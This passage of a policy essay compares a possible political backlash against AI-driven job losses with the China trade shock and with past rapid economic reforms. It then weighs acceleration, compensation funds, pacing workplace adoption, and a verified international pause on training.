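| Among the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten hardest-hit areas, relative to the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

Education and higher pay help people recover. Low-paid workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their starting pay over the next 16 years. The best-paid third lost almost nothing because they moved to other firms and industries in time. The Great Recession and the decline of coal mining followed a similar pattern.

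But those well-paid workers moved to employers that didn't compete with imports. An accountant at a shoe factory could do the same job at a hospital. If AI can do the factory's accounting, it can do the hospital's too.

In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) scored occupations on how well workers could adapt to losing their jobs, based on their savings, age, transferable skills and access to large job markets. Of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores. This is partly reassuring, but the evidence behind the scores comes mostly from local layoffs, and the researchers warn that personal advantages may count for less if AI hits many related occupations at once.

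They also found 6.1 million workers with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt. Most are in clerical jobs, and 86 percent are women. The Economic Innovation Group counts about the same number of people as most exposed to Chinese imports. So AI could hurt a group of workers as large and as vulnerable as the factory workers were, even if most exposed people cope.

The think tank's strongest argument is about geography. The United States loses about 30 million jobs to layoffs and closures in an ordinary year, and most of the workers find new ones. The China shock did lasting damage because it hit a few places so hard that workers there could find little other work. But spreading out the losses helps only up to a point. If Chinese imports eliminated 1 percent of American jobs, with local losses proportional to exposure, the ten hardest-hit areas lost 5.8 percent of theirs. AI would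 have to eliminate about 4.8 percent of jobs nationally for its ten hardest-hit areas to lose as large a share, and the average area would then be losing nearly as much.

The think tank considers a worst case in which AI displaces people much faster and more widely than Chinese imports did. It thinks this is unlikely, partly because data centers take time to build and already face political opposition. That is odd reassurance for anyone asking whether AI can keep the public's consent, because it relies on the backlash to slow the job losses. The think tank also argues that the Federal Reserve could respond to widespread unemployment by lowering interest rates, which did little for the few scattered factory towns hurt by Chinese imports. Lower rates would make people spend more, but they might not make employers choose people over cheaper software.

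This evidence is about how well workers would recover, and it is a weaker guide to how they would vote. In western Europe, people in regions exposed to Chinese imports moved to the right even when their own jobs were safe.

### Slok's case for a welcome repeat

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, accepts the comparison and finds it encouraging. In a 2026 note for the firm, he points out that national unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization because service jobs, exports and new businesses made up for the lost factory work. He expects AI to follow "the same playbook" and adds that half of the job growth since 1980 has come from occupations that didn't exist then.

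Rogelberg describes other evidence from Slok. Real American manufacturing output rose by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024, helped by cheaper Chinese parts. The number of radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade, although AI now does part of their work, which fits Slok's view that cheaper services attract more customers.

He may well be right about the totals. But the United States made those gains from trade with China and still turned against it. Factory output rose while factory employment fell, and the new jobs in exposed towns went mostly to people other than the former factory workers. If AI repeats the China shock exactly, we should expect the country to grow richer and a political backlash to follow. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025) draws the same lesson from this history and warns that AI will feed populism if most of the gains go to the owners of capital.

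### Chakravorti's Wired Belt

Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University expects the losses from AI to be concentrated, but in prosperous places. His research center's index puts 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years (The Fletcher School, *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*). In *The prophet of the ‘Wired Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself* (Chakravorti, 2026), he calls the most vulnerable areas, from Boston to Raleigh-Durham, the Wired Belt, and says they face 3.6 times the job losses and 5.2 times the lost income of the old industrial cities.

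The disagreement with the think tank is smaller than it looks. San Jose, the most vulnerable metropolitan area in the index, has 9.9 percent of its jobs at risk, compared with an average of about 6 percent across industries. The China shock produced a far wider gap. The Wired Belt's large share of the losses is probably due in good part to the size of its cities and the salaries there. The index also leaves out new jobs AI creates, and its plausible range for jobs at risk is 2.7 to 19.5 million.

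Chakravorti's political argument doesn't depend on the exact number. He told Fortune that these workers know their congressman's phone number and are good at writing, web design and data analysis, so their activism would be "much more forceful" than that of factory workers (Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*). The states most at risk already legislate on AI four times as much as the safest ones. If he is right, a backlash would come earlier than the one against Chinese imports and would aim for regulation.

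The evidence for this is thin. Massachusetts, Washington and Colorado, among the most vulnerable states, might pass more AI laws anyway because they have large technology industries and active legislatures. The first places to restrict data centers were small towns such as Port Washington and Festus, far from the Wired Belt. Votes in San Jose or Boston rarely decide a presidential election, so Chakravorti, in *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, stresses knowledge workers in swing states. North Carolina, which includes Raleigh-Durham, would be a better test of his argument than California.

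Educated workers may still be harder to placate than you would expect from their savings. Jacobs found that white-collar and blue-collar workers are about equally likely to value work for its purpose, companionship and status. An economist would count a laid-off analyst who soon finds a worse job as having adapted, but she could still be angry about it.

### Who sets the pace and who gets the blame

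In New Zealand and Poland, ministers set the pace of reform, and voters could remove them. Nobody elects the executives who decide how fast AI spreads, so people who are angry at them have to direct that anger at someone else. In Festus it fell on the city council. When private firms introduced industrial robots, it fell on immigrants. Private control therefore seems to change the target of a backlash more than its likelihood.

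Governments may also be opening themselves to blame by promoting AI, since opponents can quote their speeches if layoffs follow. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to find and classify what politicians said about AI and work in 1.5 million speeches to 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. When politicians proposed a response, it was to encourage adoption and investment 55.2 percent of the time. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to favor this and to present AI as an opportunity.

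Workers will also have fewer allies among employers. In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, an interview with Gardels, David Autor says that Chinese imports hurt American firms by suddenly underselling them. A furniture factory's owner and workers could ask for a tariff together. Autor expects most firms to welcome AI, since it lets them do the same work with fewer inputs. An insurer that saves money by replacing its claims clerks has no reason to help them restrict AI. This makes limits on the use of AI at work less likely than limits on data centers, which landowners and homeowners oppose.

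On the other hand, AI's makers are easier to blame than the makers of robots, partly because they predict the damage themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes him as saying he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. Helmut Kohl, by contrast, promised flourishing landscapes and Bill Clinton a one-way deal, and no promoter of the earlier changes forecast losses on Amodei's scale.

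People can also blame AI for the loss of jobs it can't yet do. In May 2026 Meta was preparing to dismiss about 8,000 people while it moved money into AI, according to Chakravorti. A recruiter who lost her job there could reasonably blame AI even if no model can replace her. These links between AI and layoffs are the best reason to expect a backlash to restrict AI itself, even though voters never restricted robots.

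Whether the backlash against AI resembles the earlier ones will depend partly on which parties lead it. The radical right gained votes from people whose jobs were exposed to robots, but Chueri and Törnberg found that it talks about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, as a technology to adopt. The radical left argues most clearly for restricting it. In many countries, then, displaced workers who turn to the radical right would be supporting a party that wants more AI. American politics already looks different, since most Republicans oppose having a data center in their area.

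### Losses that nobody sees

A backlash will probably be weaker, and come later, if AI mainly reduces hiring. Autor's example is clerical work. The United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but there is "no clerical capital of America" where people could watch them disappear, and nobody talks about a clerical shock. Every town lost these jobs gradually, from offices that stayed open.

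The computerization of clerical work is the best precedent for what AI has done so far, and it suggests that a large loss of jobs can pass without much political reaction. But it happened over several decades, while other office jobs were growing. AI may affect the jobs that former clerks and their children moved into. Executives were also less inclined then than AI executives are now to announce in advance that people would lose their jobs.

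### Opposition before the losses, and losses without an end

In the earlier cases people objected after they had suffered losses, but much of the political debate about AI has come before the losses. Chueri and Törnberg found that 21.8 percent of the responses politicians suggested involved regulating or restricting AI, and only 2.3 percent involved compensating workers. Talk about AI and work was still less than 1 percent of all parliamentary speech in 2026, and speeches may not lead to laws. But some parties are already arguing about whether to allow AI in workplaces at all, and on what terms, whereas earlier governments argued about compensation after the damage was done.

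Early opposition makes a backlash more likely to succeed, because it is easier to stop something before people depend on it. It also makes a mistaken backlash more likely. People who block a use of AI before trying it may never learn whether they would have gained from it, like the voters who reject a reform in Fernandez and Rodrik's model.

The other difference is that earlier shocks ended. Poland's output recovered, and the surge in Chinese imports leveled off, so reformers could ask people to hold on until the worst was over. AI keeps improving, so its disruption may not end in the same way. Artificial general intelligence would be able to do almost any intellectual work a person can. The economist Anton Korinek, whom the Carnegie Endowment also quotes, predicts that it would not be "another Industrial Revolution", which eventually rewarded workers.

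People also have less reason to adjust if AI keeps taking over new kinds of work. In the Fernandez and Rodrik example, workers retrain once the wage gap between two industries reaches 1. If they expect AI to take the new job halfway through the time they would otherwise have held it, they expect only half the benefit, so the gap has to reach 2 before retraining is worthwhile. Repeated losses may also reduce people's consent, as they did in the Irish mock referendums. Of all the differences from the earlier cases, this one would do the most to make a backlash more likely and longer. It is also the most speculative, because no earlier technology has replaced people in one kind of work after another without creating new work for them.

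### Rapid reforms that met little resistance

These cases are famous largely because a backlash followed each of them, so they can show what a backlash looks like but not how often rapid change causes one. Estonia's reform was harsher than Poland's and met far less trouble. Its economy shrank by 38 percent between 1989 and 1995 and prices rose by about 1,000 percent in 1992, according to Kattel and Raudla (2022), in *Estonia’s radical transformation*. The government abolished import tariffs and most subsidies, cut its 1993 budget by a quarter and reduced old-age pensions, yet there were only minor protests.

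Kattel and Raudla offer two reasons. Estonians had just regained their independence, and many thought it was worth the hardship. Many of the people who lost most from the reforms also could not vote. Russian speakers, about 30 percent of the population, had often worked in the large state factories, but most did not qualify for Estonian citizenship automatically because they or their families had arrived under Soviet rule. Park (1995) reports in *Explaining Estonian Citizenship Policy* that the electoral roll shrank from 1,144,309 people in March 1991 to 689,319 in September 1992. If everyone who dropped off the roll had wanted slower reform, they would have needed only about 17 percent of the remaining voters to form a majority. They would not all have voted the same way, but the reformers faced a much more favorable electorate than they would have a year earlier.

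Even so, Estonian voters heavily defeated most of the governing parties in 1995. The reforms survived, and in 1999 the winning parties again promised continuity in economic policy, according to the Jamestown Foundation. So Estonia had a mild version of Poland's backlash.

Neither of Estonia's advantages transfers easily to AI. American politicians present the race with China as a national cause that justifies some sacrifice, but more voters wanted to put local worries about electricity and water first. Some people who lose out from AI won't be able to vote in American elections, such as a call-center worker in Manila whose American client switches to a chatbot, but most American office workers can.

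*Structural Reforms and Elections* (Alesina, Furceri and colleagues, 2020) compared economic reforms with election results across 66 democracies. Voters punished governments that liberalized during a downturn or shortly before an election, and often rewarded those that did so while the economy was growing. They seemed to judge a reform by current conditions, although its benefits usually took years to arrive. Douglas, Gaidar and Balcerowicz all reformed during a crisis, so the famous cases probably make rapid change look more dangerous than it usually is. If AI brings a boom that most people can feel, voters may be more forgiving of it. But the sample leaves out reforms that governments dropped because they expected a revolt, which would make rapid change look safer than it is.

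## What the cases imply for pausing, pacing or speeding up AI

People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can all find support in the earlier cases, which do not point to a single policy. Some want to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. Some would let development continue but share the gains, and others would slow the spread of AI through workplaces. Still others hope that public anger will bring about a pause in developing more capable AI.

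### Moving fast before opposition forms

Roger Douglas advised reformers to move faster than their opponents. Applied to AI, his advice would be to remove legal obstacles now, before the people who stand to lose have organized. This assumes that most people will end up better off, that they will notice, and that by then AI will be too useful to give up. The Trump administration moved in this direction in December 2025 with an executive order against "burdensome" state rules, according to Fortune (2026).

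The best historical support for this strategy is that rapid reforms usually outlasted the reformers, as they did in New Zealand and Poland. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how AI could become just as hard to undo. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, so he presents this as a danger. As businesses, armed forces and households come to depend on AI, restricting it harms them more. Investors who paid for data centers on the assumption that AI would keep improving also stand to lose a lot. Someone who favors acceleration could see these same effects as a way to make AI hard to restrict.

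That plan has already run into trouble with data centers, where developers needed permission from towns and hundreds of places have now banned or paused construction. Software needs no building permit, so speed may still work for AI models.

The main objection is that people who can't stop a change by ordinary means may turn against the political system that allowed it. New Zealanders changed their electoral system, and in Russia the conflict between president and parliament ended with tanks in the streets. Overriding state AI rules would remove one way Americans have been able to object, at a time when many trust neither party on the issue. The reaction could be peaceful, as it was in New Zealand, but a government can't choose that in advance.

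Rapid change also makes mistakes hard to undo. Poles had some idea of where free prices would lead because many countries already had them, but no country has lived with AI that can do most office work.

### Sharing the gains

Another strategy is to let AI go ahead and pay people enough that they accept it. This can work only if the gains are large, the losers mainly mind losing income, and people believe they will be paid. The most encouraging precedent is the compensation American farmers received for losses from retaliatory tariffs, which seems to have worked politically.

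AI companies have drawn up plans of this kind themselves. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, and "efficiency dividends", which would turn higher productivity into better pay or shorter hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate:

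| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, rewards for firms that keep their workers, and accounts through which more people can own shares in AI companies |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, support for hard-hit industries, and incentives for firms to cut jobs gradually |
| Unprecedented | New taxes to replace lost incomes, perhaps through a basic income, a public investment fund or shared ownership |

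Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Anthropic also committed $350 million, which will pay for policy research and a fellowship program rather than support for displaced workers. In an essay with the same title, Amodei suggests paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax. Fortune (2026) quotes him as warning billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

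Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger measure, a bill that would require AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. A seven-member commission would run the fund, the government would get voting rights and seats on company boards, and the public would receive direct payments. Shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. A July survey found that 69 percent of Americans supported the idea, according to Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026). That support might fall during a campaign, since California's billionaire tax appears to have lost after technology leaders spent heavily against it.

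The payments would be small at first. Suppose the companies covered by the law are worth $3 trillion. If the fund owned half of them and paid out 4 percent of its value a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $176. If the government owned only 5 percent, a stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed with it in 2026, the payment would be about $18. Shares make more sense as insurance. If AI made the companies twenty times as valuable, a half stake would pay each person about $3,500 a year. But a translator who had lost her income would get the same amount as a surgeon who had lost nothing, so the fund would share the gains without directing compensation to the people who lose.

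Public ownership would also give the government a financial interest in AI companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have an incentive never to let them fail. The same interest would discourage a pause, since halting development would reduce the value of the fund and everyone's payment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Trump seems to see the political appeal too, saying that giving something back to the public would make it "very popular" (Fortune, 2026). However, the commission could use the voting rights in Sanders's bill to slow a company down.

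### Why the companies' offers may not win consent

Andy Hall, a political scientist who also studied how the China shock affected Congress, thinks the companies cannot settle these questions in advance. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) argues that affected people win social contracts through conflict and rarely receive them from the powerful. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikes and populist movements threatened something more radical. Hall compares an offer from the companies causing the disruption to a settlement proposal made before negotiations have begun, because the other side doesn't yet exist. Once it does, he expects it to demand far more than shorter working weeks and an investment fund. It might want bans on AI in whole industries, or a requirement that workers agree before any employer automates their jobs.

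East Germany's experience supports Hall's view, because generous transfers did not make up for how little say its people had over the Treuhand's sales. German social insurance is one counterexample. Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance from above in the 1880s, largely to weaken the socialists, and the system has lasted. He was responding to an organized opposition, so Hall could still argue that pressure came first. But Bismarck's reforms suggest that a rich and frightened elite can write a durable bargain without the losers writing it themselves.

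Hall also guesses that a real backlash will come if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He calls the figure arbitrary, but recent estimates give it some basis. They suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and two points would have reversed the 2024 election. Many who switch their vote will not have lost a job, because people judge the economy partly by how their neighbors and friends are doing. Voters restricted data centers six months after he wrote, without any such rise in unemployment. Hall treats that opposition as mostly separate from AI, so his forecast about jobs is still untested.

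He recommends that companies measure job losses and commit to compensation that starts automatically once losses reach a set level. This would help with time inconsistency, because the winners would make the promise before they knew how much it would cost them. OpenAI similarly proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption passes a threshold.

A trigger based only on the unemployment rate would have missed about 70 percent of the employment lost to Chinese imports, because most of the people left without work were not looking for another job. It would also miss graduates who give up looking for work and move back in with their parents. Anthropic says governments should also watch labor force participation, wages and labor's share of national income. Congress could later repeal even a good trigger, or let it lapse as it did with Trade Adjustment Assistance.

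### Pacing the spread of AI at work

A slower approach would let companies keep developing AI but would control how quickly it replaces people. This approach assumes that much of the harm comes from the speed of job losses, that displaced workers can find other work if they have time, and that governments or unions can influence employers' decisions.

The speed of job losses could matter even if the total is the same. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million American jobs and each person takes six months to find another. If the losses happen over one year, about 5 million extra people will be out of work at any moment, or nearly 3 percent of a labor force of about 170 million. If they happen over three years, the number is about 1.7 million, or 1 percent, which is below Hall's threshold. The total time people spend unemployed is the same in both cases, but fewer of them compete for each vacancy in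 the slower one, so it would probably do less damage. A slower pace doesn't help if AI also takes the jobs they would have moved to.

Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, reported in June that companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs because of AI so far that year. That is far below the level needed to raise unemployment by two percentage points, which would be about 6.8 million job losses a year if job searches lasted six months.

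The strongest historical support for pacing comes from Poland's gradual, negotiated sale of its large firms. Many of the tools for pacing AI already exist. Chinese courts have made it harder to dismiss someone just because AI can do the work. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants employers to disclose how they use AI and to guarantee that it won't lead to layoffs or pay cuts. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, insists that hospitals get the union's approval before introducing any technology that affects patient care. In May 2026, after journalists won an arbitration case, the owner of the news site Politico had to shut down two AI tools whose error-strewn reports no editor had reviewed. Notice periods and tax breaks for keeping staff would extend some of this protection to workers without a union.

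Politicians seldom propose such limits. Regulation and restriction made up only about a fifth of the responses that Chueri and Törnberg found in 33 parliaments, and much of it had little to do with layoffs:

| Main subject of proposals to regulate or restrict AI | Share of these proposals |
|---|---|
| Copyright, creative work and the media | 36.1% |
| Protecting workers from displacement | 27.2% |
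| Rules compatible with innovation | 23.7% |
| Management by algorithm, platform work and human oversight | 13.0% |

Protecting workers from displacement accounted for only about 6 percent of everything politicians proposed, and retraining employees for roughly 9 percent. Even on the left, greens were divided and social democrats leaned toward encouraging adoption. The speeches end in April 2026, before data centers became an important issue in the American midterms, so the balance may have shifted since. But anyone who wants to pace AI would have to persuade most mainstream parties.

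The main objection to pacing is that employers can avoid the rules. A company that must give a year's notice before dismissing its translators can stop replacing those who leave. A new company with no translators can take its customers, and the law then protects jobs at a firm that is going bankrupt. Pacing works best where the work can't easily move to a competitor, as in hospitals and public services. Elsewhere it needs rules that cover a whole industry, and those can protect established companies from new ones.

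### Using the backlash to win a pause

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe see public anger as their best chance of stopping it. For this to work:

1. Developing more capable AI must be dangerous enough to justify a halt.
2. People angry about jobs, bills or billionaires must support a halt to research, which affects them less directly.
3. The resulting law must cover the dangerous research.
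4. Rival countries must stop too.
5. The halt must last long enough to deal with the danger, and must be possible to end.

The China shock gives the strategy some support, because an angry minority in closely divided states helped to overturn a long-standing trade policy.

According to Barnett, a halt would require governments to ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips as factories made them, and restrict some research. A fixed limit would soon stop working because, by the estimates he cites, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today might need about 1,200 after four years at the slow end of that range, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast end.

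He thinks public support for such a halt could weaken with time, because people may come to rely on AI for medical advances, dangerous work or companionship and oppose anything that seems to threaten it. He adds that job losses or criminal misuse might counteract this. He mentions this only briefly and offers no evidence on which effect would be stronger. The cases suggest that both effects will grow together. Software that replaces an insurer's clerks gives them a reason to want restrictions and makes the insurer dependent on AI. A backlash driven by unemployment would therefore tend to come when restricting AI had become expensive. People who lose jobs may also blame something else, as many voters exposed to robots blamed immigrants and imports.

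The opposite worry is that a pause would be too hard to end. In 2023, before any large backlash, critics of an indefinite pause warned that people afraid for their jobs could take over a temporary one and keep extending it. Germany ordered a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the government later phased out nuclear power entirely. But when biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different species in 1974, they resumed them once they had agreed on safety rules.

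The difference may be what people want from the halt. Safety rules could satisfy the biologists. But a model that passes every safety test could still take an accountant's job, so she would have no reason to support ending the pause. Including people like her makes a coalition more likely to win a pause but less likely to agree on when to end it. Whether that is a serious drawback depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, and we can't learn that from the history of economic reform.

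### Measures that miss their target

People who oppose AI are worried about different things, and a measure that addresses one worry may do nothing about the others:

| Measure | Local bills and water | Jobs lost to existing AI | The most dangerous research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town bans a data center | Protects the town | Little effect | Moves it, or slows it if many places do the same |
| Limits on replacing workers | No effect | Slows the losses | No effect |
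| Halt to training more capable models | May reduce new building | No effect | Stops it, if every country complies |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | No effect | Pays everyone, including the losers | No effect, unless the fund votes to slow down |

Bans on data centers make computing scarcer and more expensive, which could slow all AI a little. But a company that can't build in Ohio can build in another state or abroad, and it may reserve scarce chips for its own research. Bans could even make a later pause harder to enforce. Barnett's plan depends on keeping chips in a few large, monitored sites, and if local opposition scatters them across many smaller buildings and countries, inspectors will have more sites to find.

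Limits on AI at work would also not address his greatest worry, AI that speeds up AI research. A law against dismissing clerks would not stop an AI company from using its own models to design better ones. Amodei's proposal covers automated research but not job losses. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block a release because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

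A halt to training would leave today's models running. Barnett wants this because people would lose less. But companies have only begun to use what existing models can do, and many clerical workers could still lose their jobs. If their anger had helped bring about the halt, they might feel cheated.

Amodei sees hostility to data centers as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, cheaper electricity wouldn't end the hostility. The surveys give his theory only weak support, because voters worried more about their bills than about AI. One law could combine protection from higher bills, notice before layoffs and a halt to the largest training runs. Groups that each want one of these measures would have a reason to support the whole law, but also a reason to settle for their own part if someone offered it separately.

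### Would restrictions hand the lead to China?

Whatever the restriction, its opponents argue that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead. The strength of this argument depends on what the restriction covers.

The argument that the United States must move quickly to compete with China is weakest against limits on replacing workers. China itself limits driverless taxis and dismissals. Using AI more slowly in offices and taxis would slow American economic growth somewhat, but it would not stop American companies from building the most capable models. Advocates of speed can correctly answer that companies need paying customers to fund research, but notice periods would not drive away most of those customers.

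Data center bans affect the race more directly, because computing power is one of the main things that decides who leads. But the country with the most computing power could lose the race if it lost the public's consent. The companies that pushed ahead in Port Washington and Festus helped create the opposition that now restricts them, so winning agreement first may be faster in the end.

The argument is strongest against a pause by one country alone, and Barnett largely accepts that point. He thinks governments will agree to a long halt only if they can check that their rivals have stopped too, and he suggests building the halt around an agreement between the United States and China. He cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept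 such inspections for AI, but thinks they might if they came to see them as the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

AI chips would be easier to inspect than missiles, because very few factories make the most advanced ones and governments could count new ones fairly easily. Trained models would be harder to inspect. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and no country could prove that it had deleted every copy. An agreement to stop would therefore be much easier to check before anyone had trained a dangerous model than afterwards.
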